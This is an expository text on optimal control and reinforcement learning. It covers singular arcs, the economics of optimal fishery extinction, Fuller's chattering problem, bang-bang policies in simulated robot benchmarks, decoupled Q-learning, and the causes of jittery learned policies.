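The formal version is to differentiate the switching function with respect to time until the action appears. In the fishery, the action h first appears in the second derivative, with coefficient −pF″(x) = 2rp/K. For an action that maximizes the Hamiltonian, this coefficient must be nonnegative if the action first appears in the second derivative and nonpositive if it first appears in the fourth. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) calls these cases singular arcs of order one and order two.

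Passing the test is necessary for a singular arc to be optimal. If the coefficient is nonzero and has the right sign, the arc is also locally optimal under some further conditions, at least over a short enough time. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) applies the test to a fishery next to a marine reserve, where the coefficient is always positive, so every singular arc is a local maximum. According to the paper, the singular effort is usable only while it lies between the smallest and largest allowed effort. In the worked example, a fleet that could catch only 10,000 tonnes a year could not hold the stock at 45,000.

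### When extinction pays

As δ rises, x\* shrinks, and it reaches zero at δ = r. If δ is greater than r, F(x) − δx is negative for every positive stock, so its maximum is at x = 0. The best plan is then to fish at the limit until no fish are left. With δ = 0.6, for example, this is best because the owner discounts future income at 60% a year and the stock grows by at most 50% a year. At a capacity of 30,000 tonnes a year, fishing out an unfished stock takes 4.7 years.

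Few owners discount at 60%, but many species grow slowly, and if r were 0.03, a discount rate of 5% would be enough. An owner who could sell all 100,000 tonnes at once would receive 100,000. Selling half and harvesting the rest at the highest sustainable rate, 750 tonnes a year, would be worth 65,000.

The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), with the blue whale as his example. He showed that a sole owner who maximizes present value could destroy the stock, although people often blamed overfishing on open access, where nobody gains by leaving fish for others to catch. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes Clark as saying that extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive potential. Struben's version of the whale model sets that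 potential at about 10% a year, so the threshold is a discount rate of about 20%.

Clark's threshold is twice the one derived above, where fishing was free. A factor of 2 appears if the profit on each tonne is proportional to the stock, and so approaches zero for the last fish. The same integration by parts then shows that extinction is optimal only if δ is at least 2r. The owner has more reason to wait, because waiting lets the stock grow and also makes each tonne cheaper to catch.

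If the last fish cost more to catch than they are worth, extinction is never optimal in this model. Clark, Clarke and Munro assume that the catch is proportional to effort times stock, so a boat takes twice as long to catch a tonne when there are half as many fish. The cost per tonne is c(x) = c/(qx), where c is the cost of a unit of effort and q measures how easily the fish are caught. With a price P per tonne, the target satisfies

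F′(x\*) − c′(x\*)F(x\*)/(P − c(x\*)) = δ.

Because c′ is negative, the second term increases the return on leaving fish in the sea. The table below again uses r = 0.5 and K = 100,000, with costs set so that fishing breaks even at a stock of 20,000 tonnes.

| Discount rate δ | Target stock, free fishing | Yearly harvest, free fishing | Target stock, with costs | Yearly harvest, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
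| 0 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.05 | 45,000 | 12,375 | 56,800 | 12,270 |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 9,375 | 45,900 | 12,420 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 34,600 | 11,320 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 29,000 | 10,290 |

When costs are included, the target is never below 20,000 tonnes, whatever the discount rate. The objective is linear in the action in both cases, so linearity alone does not determine whether the stock ends at an extreme.

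Economists have disputed how general the extinction result is, largely because of such assumptions. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, examined a widely recognized model in which eliminating a slow-growing species could be best for society. He changed only the assumption about harvest technology, replacing it with one from an earlier article by Gordon, and found that even a species with very low growth survived.

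*The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) changes the objective by making the benefit a nonlinear function of the harvest. When the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is then optimal only if the initial stock is small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) also considers species that cannot survive below some minimum population. For these species, extinction is optimal at any discount rate if the initial stock is small enough.

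Clark, Clarke and Munro studied the case where an owner cannot resell fishing boats. Once the owner has bought the boats, their price no longer affects the decision to fish, so the target stock is lower than for an owner who still has to buy them. If the fleet is too small to hold a recovering stock at this lower target, the stock will grow past it, so the owner should start fishing at full capacity before the stock reaches the target.

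### Fuller's problem

The fishery's best plan switches directly from a limit to the moderate harvest. The cart cannot switch directly from a limit to an intermediate value of u if its objective is to minimize the total squared distance from the mark, ∫x² dt, instead of the time taken. The dynamics are still dx/dt = v and dv/dt = u, with u between −1 and 1. This is called Fuller's problem, after the researcher who discovered its unusual solution.

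The Hamiltonian is H = −x² + p₁v + p₂u, so p₂ is again the switching function. Its first four time derivatives are −p₁, −2x, −2v and −2u. If p₂ is zero for a stretch of time, all of these must be zero too, so the only singular arc is to stay still on the mark with the motor off. The arc has order two because the action first appears in the fourth derivative, and it passes the Legendre–Clebsch test because the action's coefficient there is negative.

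The motor must keep reversing until the cart arrives, because there can be no final stretch of constant thrust, however short. Suppose there were one with u = 1, ending on arrival at time T. At time T, p₂ and its first three derivatives are all zero, and during the final stretch its fourth derivative is −2. Integrating backwards gives p₂ = −(T − t)⁴/12, which is negative before arrival. But a negative switching function requires u = −1, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming u = −1 leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

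The fishery avoids this problem because its action appears in the second derivative with a positive coefficient. If the fleet is fishing at its upper limit just before the stock reaches x\*, the switching function is positive, which is the sign the upper limit requires. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* states the general result that a higher-order singular arc cannot connect directly to a stretch at a limit, and the control must chatter as it approaches the arc.

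Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, give the exact pattern. The cart still arrives in a finite time, because each interval between switches is shorter than the previous one by a constant factor μ, the root between 0 and 1 of

μ⁴ − 3μ³ − 4μ² − 3μ + 1 = 0.

This gives μ ≈ 0.242, so each interval is about a quarter as long as the one before. The ratio is constant because the problem is the same at every scale. If a path is optimal, so is the path with its times and velocities multiplied by μ and its positions by μ².

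The switching curve has the same form as in the minimum-time problem, x = −ξv|v|, but ξ is about 0.445 instead of 0.5. The cart therefore brakes slightly too late to stop on the mark and overshoots. From rest at x = −1, it accelerates for 1.029 seconds and then applies full reverse thrust for 1.278 seconds. The next intervals last 0.309, 0.075 and 0.018 seconds. The cart overshoots by 0.059 units, then by 0.0034 in the other direction, then by 0.0002, and comes to rest 2.715 seconds after the start. Overshooting helps because the cart spends less time far from the mark, and small errors near the mark are almost negligible once squared.

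Almost all of this benefit comes from the first extra switch. In the table below, the two-switch trip follows the optimal path until it first stops beyond the mark, then takes the least-time path back to the mark.

| Trip from rest at x = −1 | Time to come to rest | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| One switch (minimum time) | 2 s | 0.766667 |
| Two switches | 2.542 s | 0.764020 |
| Infinitely many switches (optimal) | 2.715 s | 0.764018 |

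The minimum-time trip is 0.35% worse than the optimum, and the two-switch trip is only 0.0003% worse. The exact optimum requires infinitely many switches, but switching more than twice has almost no practical benefit for this cart.

### Chattering in other problems

*Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024) recounts that researchers viewed Fuller's problem as an oddity until Kupka proved that solutions like those of Fuller's problem are ubiquitous among problems with enough state variables. These solutions satisfy the maximum principle but need not be optimal.

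Minimum-time problems can also chatter if they include limits on the state. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) studies machines whose controller sets the rate of change of jerk, where jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. The fastest motion chatters as the machine approaches its speed limit. Engineers normally use a simpler motion without chattering, which takes 12.6667 seconds instead of 12.6645 in the paper's main example. In a reduced form of the problem, the simpler motion's objective value is about 0.11% above the optimum, a small difference that the paper gives as the reason the chattering went unnoticed for so long. But the difference can grow without limit as the controller's range shrinks and the other limits stay fixed.

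In *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues (2013) remove chattering by adding ε times the total variation of the action to the cost. Infinitely many full reversals have infinite total variation, so the new optimum cannot contain them. They prove that, under conditions on how well the control can steer the system, the penalized solution's cost without the penalty approaches the original problem's minimum as ε approaches zero. For the cart, the two-switch trip has one more full reversal than the minimum-time trip, which adds 2ε to its cost. Its smaller squared distance outweighs this penalty only if ε is below about 0.0013.

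A fixed time step also limits the number of switches. If the controller can change its action only every 0.05 seconds, the intervals of 1.278, 0.309 and 0.075 seconds are longer than a step, but the next one, of 0.018 seconds, is shorter. Including it would require a step almost three times shorter, and each further interval would require dividing the step by about four again. *Solving optimal control problems with non-smooth solutions using an integrated residual method* (2022) shows the same effect in a variant of Fuller's problem, solved with 20 time intervals of adjustable length. The computed control switches a finite number of times and takes some values between the limits, which the exact optimum never does before the cart comes to rest.

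Once the cart has settled at its target, the best action is zero. A controller that can only choose 1 or −1 has to alternate between them. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, this can keep the cart within a band 0.0025 units wide, but the motor runs at full force indefinitely.

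## Simulated robots restricted to full force

Restricting the cart's controller to 1 or −1 has little effect on its performance until the cart reaches its target. Seyde and colleagues, whose 2021 paper worked through the three action costs, measured how the same restriction affects a learning agent's performance. Practitioners had often seen agents with Gaussian policies settle on actions at the limits. If these agents gain nothing from the values in between, agents restricted to the limits should score just as well.

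### Replacing the Gaussian with a coin flip

The tests used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that a program moves by applying forces at the joints. In two of them, the program has to swing a pole upright on a cart and balance it. In the others, a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot, a dog and a humanoid have to walk or run, and a finger has to spin an object. Only the humanoid's walk and one of the pole tasks penalize large actions.

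Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian policy with a Bernoulli distribution. The network outputs one probability per joint, and the joint receives its maximum action with that probability and its minimum otherwise. A simulated robot with six joints has 2⁶, or 64, possible actions at each step.

They made this change in four algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves its policy in small steps, using only fresh data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO) also reuses old data, but weights sampled actions by the critic's estimates and fits the policy to the weighted actions. DreamerV2 learns a model of the dynamics from camera images and trains its policy inside that model.

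SAC and DreamerV2 train the policy with the gradient of the estimated return through the sampled action. A bang-bang policy samples either −1 or 1, and this discrete choice has no such gradient, so the bang-bang versions use an approximation that introduces some bias. MPO doesn't need this gradient, which is why the closer analysis used MPO.

### Scores and action histograms

On most tasks, the bang-bang agents learned about as fast as the Gaussian agents and reached about the same return, whichever algorithm trained them. The clearest exception was the pole task with an action penalty. The bang-bang agent swung the pole up and balanced it, but it kept incurring the penalty for full force where a small push would have been enough. With SAC, bang-bang agents also did worse on the pole tasks in general. SAC adjusts the policy toward a set amount of randomness, which is measured on a different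 scale for policies that choose between two extremes than for Gaussian policies. With so few actions to choose from, the policy could also settle too early.

On the finger task, the Gaussian version of DreamerV2 had some trouble learning to spin the object from images, and the bang-bang version did not perform well. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a dynamics model is harder to learn from extreme inputs alone.

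They also recorded the actions of trained Gaussian MPO policies over 1,000 steps and sorted them into 11 bins. On the finger, walker and four-legged tasks, the actions were concentrated in the outermost bins. On the pole task with an action cost, the policy used full force to swing the pole and near-zero actions to balance it. The humanoid's actions varied between joints and between training runs, so its action cost did not reliably prevent saturation.

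The amount of saturation also depends on the algorithm. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often two algorithms' actions exceed 95% of the limit on nine simulated navigation and pushing tasks. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one algorithm and 92.3% with the other. For a four-legged robot in the hardest maze, the shares were 60.7% and 35.5%. Both algorithms had the same task in each case, so the optimal policy alone can't explain the differences.

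### Separating exploration from the final policy

Equal scores could mean that the best behaviour needs only extreme actions, or that bang-bang agents explore better and so make up for a cruder final policy. To separate these explanations, Seyde and colleagues trained new student policies to imitate a fully trained Gaussian teacher. Each student acted in the simulation and learned to match the teacher's action for every state it reached. For bang-bang students, that action was first converted to one of the two limits. The students didn't have to discover what earns reward, so exploration mattered much less.

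The bang-bang students did about as well as the Gaussian students on every task except the humanoid task. Rounding an action of 0.95 to 1 changes little, but rounding 0.2 to 1 multiplies the force by five, so the result suggests that on most tasks the teacher's actions were already near the limits or its moderate actions made little difference.

The humanoid task was not among the reported exceptions when bang-bang agents learned from reward. The humanoid's full-force gait probably differs from the Gaussian policy's gait, so an agent can find it by trial and error but not by rounding that policy's actions.

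### Faulty sensors and the body as a filter

Control engineers have a standard objection to full force, which is that small errors in timing or measurement cause large overshoots. The cart that switched 0.05 seconds late was an example. To check for this, Seyde and colleagues trained agents on bodies with altered masses, limb lengths, friction and damping. They also took agents trained with perfect sensors and introduced one fault at a time:

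- They cut the control frequency to 10% of its normal value on the pole task, 20% on the walker and 25% on the four-legged robot.
- With a probability of 5%, a sensor reading froze for five steps.
- With the same probability, a reading dropped to zero for five steps.
- All readings arrived six steps late.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 distorted the readings.

The bang-bang and Gaussian agents performed similarly in both sets of tests. However, the Gaussian policies were themselves close to bang-bang on several of these tasks, which weakens this result as evidence for full force. A more informative comparison is with Gaussian agents trained with action penalties to act gently, which were only slightly more robust to the same faults.

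The paper suggests that the robot's body acts as a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and suppresses fast ones. For example, the cart that stays near its mark by alternating between 1 and −1 can stay within a band a hundredth as wide if its time steps are a tenth as long. The tasks in the study run at 40 to 100 actions per second, so rapidly alternating between the limits moves a heavy body almost as a steady, moderate force would.

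The filter smooths the body's motion, but a real motor and its gears would still have to reverse at full force dozens of times a second. The simulator doesn't model wear or overheating, and most of the rewards don't penalize them.

### When a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

The obvious remedy is to penalize actions in the reward. Seyde and colleagues trained Gaussian agents on the walker and the four-legged robot with a penalty on action magnitude, a penalty on action change, and both together. For the action-change penalty, they added the previous action to the observed state because the reward would otherwise depend on something the policy couldn't observe.

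The penalties produced smaller and smoother actions. The walker found another gait that scored almost as well under the original reward, according to the project page by Seyde and colleagues. The four-legged robot traded some task performance for smaller actions.

The penalties did more harm when rewards were rare. In the sparse versions of the walker and four-legged tasks, the agent earned nothing at any step where its original reward was below 0.5. The penalized version then subtracted

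0.5 × (a₁² + … + a_N²)/N

at each step, where N is the number of joints. An untrained agent almost never earns the reward, but it can lower the penalty immediately by making its actions smaller. Smaller actions in turn make it less likely to reach the reward. The Gaussian agents converged to a return of zero on these tasks and on the sparse pole task. So did bang-off-bang agents.

Only the bang-bang agents solved the penalized tasks. Because a² is 1 at both limits, their penalty was exactly 0.5 at every step, or 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps, whichever actions they chose. A constant penalty can't favour one action over another, so it didn't affect what they learned. They still incurred it in full after they had learned the task.

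Full-force actions also move an agent over a larger area. A point mass's velocity is the sum of its past accelerations, so random actions spread the mass out in proportion to their standard deviation. A fair coin flip between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible in this range. Choosing equally among −1, 0 and 1 gives 0.82, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 spreads the mass about half as far as the coin flip. In the study's point-mass tests, the bang-bang agent covered the largest area, and adding an action cost widened the gap because the other agents then used smaller actions. The bang-bang agent could also escape small rewards near the start more easily, but it had trouble staying at the largest reward.

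The type of policy that is optimal in theory is not always the best one to train. On a pendulum task with a cost proportional to the action's magnitude, the optimal control is bang-off-bang. Yet Gaussian agents learned this task much faster than bang-off-bang agents, which explored slowly because they often applied no torque.

### Rewards that put no price on action

Most of the Control Suite's rewards depend only on the state. If a coin-flip policy matches a continuous policy on such a task, the continuous policy's score isn't evidence that it has learned fine control. An algorithm may also rank highly because it explores well, even though its final policy would damage a real robot. Seyde and colleagues conclude that return alone isn't enough to compare algorithms intended for real machines. Adding a penalty to every benchmark wouldn't solve the problem, because the penalty also makes exploration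 harder and so changes which algorithm scores highest.

Agents outside robotics can also overuse actions when the reward doesn't penalize them. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an agent guides a simulated aircraft along a route. Its reward initially depended on the distance from the route's centreline and on a successful exit, with no penalty for issuing instructions. After 2 million training steps, the agent issued an instruction at almost every step, averaging 113 per episode, and frequently alternated between left and right.

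### Q-learning with a few action levels

If two actions per joint are enough, an agent may not need a separate policy network. In *Q-learning*, the agent trains only a critic and takes the action with the highest estimated return. This is simple when there are few actions to compare, but a simulated dog with 38 joints and three possible actions per joint has 3³⁸ combinations, more than a billion billion.

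Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, avoid the explosion by giving each joint its own estimate and averaging them:

Q(s, a) = (Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Q_M(s, a_M))/M.

Each Q_j depends on the whole state s but only on its own joint's action. Their average is highest when each Q_j is highest, so each joint can choose its action separately. The dog now needs 3 × 38, or 114, outputs. The algorithm is called Decoupled Q-Networks, or DecQN.

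This sum can't represent every relationship between joints. Suppose two joints earn a high reward if both choose 1 or both choose −1, and a low reward if they choose differently. In any sum of separate terms,

Q(1, 1) + Q(−1, −1) = Q(1, −1) + Q(−1, 1),

but in this game the left side should be larger than the right. DecQN failed to solve such a game consistently when it lasted one step and the penalty for disagreement was high. It did solve a version lasting 1,000 steps, in which the actions were accelerations. There, both joints could observe the current velocities and coordinate through them.

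Robots resemble the longer game, which may be why the decoupling works so well on them. With the levels −1, 0 and 1, DecQN matched two leading continuous-action algorithms on Control Suite tasks, including those with the 38-joint dog, and on robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, MetaWorld. With only two levels and camera images as input, it was competitive on several tasks but weaker on the humanoid.

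The number of levels a task needs depends on what the action controls. For Mini Cheetah, a simulated four-legged robot, the actions were target angles for the leg joints, and DecQN used 31 levels per joint. A target at the limit commands a leg to move to the end of its range, and the robot's body smooths out the jump less.

With many levels, the agent can also benefit from knowing their order. An ordinary discrete policy treats 0.5 and 0.6 as unrelated options, so the agent learns nothing about one from finding that the other works well. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the probabilities decrease on both sides of a single most likely level. Agents with this constraint learned faster than the alternatives tested, especially on humanoid tasks. Unlike the coin flip, however,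 this design cannot try both limits often while never trying the middle.

### Adding levels during training

Coarse actions help an agent find rewards, and fine actions let it move gently once it has found them. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by starting DecQN with only −1 and 1, then adding levels in between for a total of 3, 5 and finally 9. The agent adds levels on a fixed schedule or when its return stops improving. The network has outputs for all nine levels from the start, so its shared layers already give the new levels reasonable value estimates when they become available.

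The tests used Control Suite tasks with added penalties for large actions, because the original tasks generally have none. The growing agent ended with better policies than an agent fixed at two action levels and explored better than one fixed at nine. A larger penalty made its actions noticeably smoother and reduced the original, unpenalized reward only slightly. On the tasks compared, its actions were at least as smooth as a continuous-action algorithm's.

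Starting with two levels worked badly when the actions set a robot arm's velocity. The earlier cart shows why. If its action set its velocity instead of its acceleration, alternating between 1 and −1 every 0.1 seconds would move it back and forth by 0.1 units, 40 times as far as before. The agent performed well on these tasks only after adding finer levels. Another version, which started with 9 levels and grew to 65, learned stably.

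*Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that refines the action within each decision instead of over the course of training. The agent divides the action range into a few intervals, picks one, divides that interval again and repeats. With three rounds of three intervals, it can choose among 27 final intervals after evaluating nine options. However, a wrong choice in the first round rules out the right action for that step.

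Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, tried adding new levels only where the critic's estimates were high, but the selection made no difference. For each joint, the average estimates for the nine levels differed by only about 0.5% to 3%, so the rule always added every level. One possible reason is that averaging over many states hides the fact that a level may be good in one state and bad in another.

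Starting with fewer levels did help. Agents that started with three levels averaged 927 on the four-legged walking task, while those that had all nine from the beginning averaged 818. The gap came from two of the five training runs, which did much worse than the others.

The same study reran the 2021 coin-flip policy with MPO. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, on five of its eight tasks.

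| Task | Bang-bang MPO, 2 levels | Growing Q-Networks, 2 to 9 levels | SGQN, 3 to 9 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 648 | 603 | 788 |
| Hopper hop | 203 | 174 | 257 |
| Four-legged walk | 812 | 739 | 924 |
| Walker run | 738 | 585 | 713 |
| Walker walk | 967 | 948 | 957 |

Five years after the original study, the policy restricted to full force was still the best of the seven methods compared on both walker tasks. But the differences between methods are hard to interpret. SGQN updated its network after every step and Growing Q-Networks only after every eighth, and Nooranbakht and colleagues didn't test how much this contributed to the differences. They also reran DecQN without tuning it, and it scored only 389 on the walker's walk task, far below what its 2022 results suggested.

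### What extreme actions lose in discrete time

These experiments compare scores, but they don't establish how much an agent restricted to full force could lose on an untested task. In discrete time, the restriction can cause a loss even when actions aren't penalized, as happened with the cart with 0.3-second steps. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the loss for one class of problems, in which a robot must stay away from danger.

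A run's score in these problems is its smallest safety margin, such as the shortest distance to an obstacle at any step. Let V\* be the best achievable score and V^BB the best score with extreme actions only. With no opponent or other disturbance working against the robot, the bound is

V\* − V^BB ≤ L_f L_V C_u K.

Here L_f is the maximum change in the next state per unit change in the action, and L_V is the maximum change in the best achievable score per unit change in the state. C_u is the largest distance from an allowed action to the nearest extreme one, which is 1 when the action is a single number between −1 and 1. K is the number of steps.

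The proof of the bound replaces the best action at each step with the nearest extreme action. Each replacement moves the next state by at most L_f C_u, which lowers the best achievable score by at most L_V L_f C_u. Taking the smallest margin over the run can't increase this loss, and the loss can occur at most K times.

Suppose a cart in a lane can move sideways at a speed of up to 1, in steps of 0.1 seconds, and starts in the middle with 1 unit on each side. For a run of 10 steps, L_f is 0.1 and the other two factors are 1, so the bound is 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 1. A controller that can choose zero speed keeps the full margin of 1. A bang-bang controller has to move 0.1 units to one side and back, so its smallest margin is 0.9. The actual loss is 0.1, a tenth of the bound.

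Halving the time step halves the actual loss but leaves the bound unchanged, because L_f falls to 0.05 while K rises to 20. Feng and colleagues therefore use a separate argument to show that the loss disappears as the steps become shorter. A controller can imitate a moderate action by dividing its time between the limits, so that six short steps at 1 and two at −1 average 0.5. They prove that the gap between the resulting path and the optimal one shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the step length.

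The loss can be large when there is no room to alternate. Their example is a robot on a knife-edge ridge, where any full-force action immediately sends it over the side. Such cases were rare in their tests. For a simulated car and a two-link arm, bang-bang policies stayed safe from nearly all states where safety was possible, except when the time step was half a second.

A shorter time step didn't always help a learned controller. In a task where two cars must pass each other beside a stranded vehicle, the success rate was at least 93% for steps between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, but it fell to 79% at 0.3 seconds and 82% at 0.025 seconds. With very short steps, errors in the learned values have more opportunities to build up. The two extreme actions also lead to almost the same next state, so a small error can reverse the choice between them.

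Even a safe bang-bang controller may switch constantly between extremes, for example when a quadrotor flies through the middle of a narrow gate. Feng and colleagues offer a version that also includes the midpoint of each action's range. For the cart in the lane, this third option eliminates the loss because the cart can stay in the middle.

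## Why learned policies switch when a moderate action is best

Most of the simulated robots' rewards did not penalize large actions, so full force may have been close to optimal. Extreme actions are easier to recognize as a mistake in a task where the best action is known to be moderate. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built such a task in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents still learned to switch between extremes.

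### A tracking task with a known answer

In this task, a single number c must follow a goal g. The agent observes the error s = g − c and picks an action a, which the system adds to c. The best action is a = s, because it removes the error in one step. The task has no noise or inertia, yet the trained agents learned something close to a two-valued rule, with one large action for positive errors and the opposite action for negative ones, and their actions oscillated. Mysore and colleagues illustrate this with TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state instead of a distribution, and report similar behaviour from the other algorithms they tested.

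Suppose that actions can range from −1 to 1 and that the error starts at 0.6. The two rules then produce these steps:

| Step | Error, ideal rule | Action, ideal rule | Error, two-valued rule | Action, two-valued rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

The two-valued rule never settles, and its mean absolute error is 0.5. The agent overshoots because it has to hold a full action for a whole step, like the cart that could change its thrust only every 0.3 seconds.

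A policy can oscillate like this without being exactly two-valued. If the action is k times the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The oscillation dies out if k is between 1 and 2, but if k is above 2 it grows until the action limits stop it. With k = 3, an initial error of 0.1 becomes −0.2, then 0.4, then −0.6, and then alternates between 0.4 and −0.6 with the action at its limits.

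When Mysore and colleagues added a penalty on differences between actions, the same network learned a rule much closer to the ideal one, so it was able to represent a better rule than the one it learned without the penalty. They suggest that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local minimum that the agent fails to leave.

A calculation shows how a learned policy could switch between extremes even when a moderate action is best. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the size of the new error, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent acts ideally from the next step on, landing 0.4 away from the goal instead of on it lowers the return by 0.4. But the critic estimates the return under the agent's current policy. If that policy uses only the two extreme actions, an error of e is followed by an error of size 1 − e, then e again, and so on. The discounted sum of these errors is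 about 49.75 + 0.5e, so landing 0.4 away now lowers the return by only 0.2 out of about 50. The ideal action is still best, but a 1% error in the critic's estimate could easily hide the difference.

### A flat critic

Outside this task, most machines have inertia, which filters out rapid changes in the action. Shamass (2026) argues in *ZAPS-DA* that jittery and smooth steering commands with the same average therefore lead to almost identical next states and critic estimates, so training does not discourage the jitter. Shamass calls this the flat Q-landscape problem, where Q is the critic's estimate.

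A test in the same work supports this explanation. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with one action for steering and one for throttle and brake, Shamass replaced stored actions with smoothed ones and checked how much the critic's estimate fell. The strictest setting allowed a fall of at most 2% for steering and 0.6% for throttle. About 99% of the smoothed steering actions and 98% of the smoothed throttle actions stayed within these limits.

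This test is lenient, however. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate covers roughly the next 100 steps, so a single steering command could lose about two steps' reward, or 2% of the estimate, and still pass. The critic's near-equal estimates for the two kinds of action were also not completely accurate. A policy trained to imitate the smoothed actions earned 6.3% less reward, a difference of borderline significance. In a separate comparison, it also crashed more often in each of three training runs.

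A flat critic explains why jitter persists, but not why it arises. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, offer a mechanism. Let a\*(s) be the action with the highest estimate in state s. For a single state variable and a single action, implicit differentiation gives

da\*/ds = M/μ,

where M is the rate at which the critic's slope in the action changes with the state, and μ is the critic's curvature in the action at its peak. Suppose the slope changes by 0.1 between two neighbouring states. If μ is 2, the best action moves by 0.05. If μ is 0.1, it moves by 1, from the middle of the range to a limit. On a flat critic, small estimation errors therefore move the best action a long way.

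Lee and colleagues measured how often this slope reversed direction between steps. With ordinary TD3, it reversed on 25% of steps in a pendulum task and 36% in a task with a simulated four-legged ant. They then changed only the critic's training, to keep the slope steadier and the peak more curved. On the pendulum, reversals fell to 2% of steps, and the smoothness score, a frequency-weighted measure of how much the action fluctuates, fell from 1.59 to 0.35. On the ant, reversals fell only to 33%, and the score from 2.04 to 1.77. Jitter fell more in the task where the critic's slope steadied more, which is good evidence that the critic causes much of the jitter.

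The formula applies only where the critic has a single smooth peak inside the action range. On five of the six tasks, the ordinary critics curved downwards in every action direction in only 14% to 47% of the states visited. *POISE* (2026) found that an ordinary critic for a simulated one-legged hopper had several ridges, and that the best action jumped between them from one step to the next. Such jumps can occur even if each ridge is sharply curved, so jitter can come from a critic with several ridges as well as from a flat one.

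The formula also doesn't cover policies whose best action is at a limit. Lee and colleagues say that policies ending in tanh rarely saturate in practice, but Seyde and colleagues found Gaussian policies concentrated at the limits on several tasks. The flat-critic explanation is therefore stronger for jitter than for saturation. Oscillation also doesn't require inertia, since policies oscillate on the tracking task, where every action has its full effect within one step.

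### Observation noise and steep policies

Real sensors add noise to the state, and a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in its input passes this noise on to the motors. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate this effect from the policy's response to real changes in the state. If the policy receives o = s + ε, where ε is noise, its action changes at the rate

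da/dt = J(o) ds/dt + J(o) dε/dt.

J is the policy's *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes that gives the change in each action per unit change in each input. The first term is the response to the state's motion and the second is the response to noise. The state usually moves in only a few directions, so the policy's actions can change gradually along the state's path and still change steeply in other directions. Noise can point in any direction, so its effect depends on the steepest direction.

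In the tracking task, suppose the noise changes by 0.04 between two readings. A policy with slope 1 changes its action by 0.04, which is barely noticeable, while a policy with slope 20 changes it by 0.8.

Ahn and colleagues trained agents on exact observations and then added noise during testing. The table shows the smoothness scores of ordinary agents, where lower is smoother. Noise is given as a percentage of each reading's normal standard deviation.

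| Task and algorithm | No noise | Noise up to 10% | Noise up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.94 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Two-legged walker, PPO | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Two-legged walker, SAC | 1.27 | 1.58 | 2.59 |

Noise increased jitter in every case and doubled the SAC walker's score. But with exact observations, the scores were already about half their highest values or more, so noise can't be the only cause. The experiment added noise only during testing, so it doesn't show whether training with noise makes policies steeper.

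Even a correct policy can amplify noise. The optimal policy for the minimum-time cart jumps from 1 to −1 at the switching curve, so even slight noise near the curve can reverse the thrust. Jitter that occurs only near a necessary switch may therefore come from sensor noise rather than a fault in training.

### Controllers faster than their systems

Engineers often run controllers several times faster than the machine can respond, which helps separate noise from real motion. Mysore and colleagues observed that neural networks run at such high rates seemed more prone to jitter. They compared tasks and found that a smoothness penalty helped much more with a pendulum, a lunar lander and a quadrotor than with an ant or a robot arm reaching for a target, where the dynamics left less room for improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in many ways besides speed.

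Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give a reason to expect such an effect. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the difference that one action makes to the return shrinks in proportion to the time step. With a step of length δt, the critic's target has the form

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt × A(s, a).

V(s) is the value of the state, and A(s, a) is the advantage of an action per second that the agent holds it. As δt approaches zero, Q approaches V, which contains no information about which action is better.

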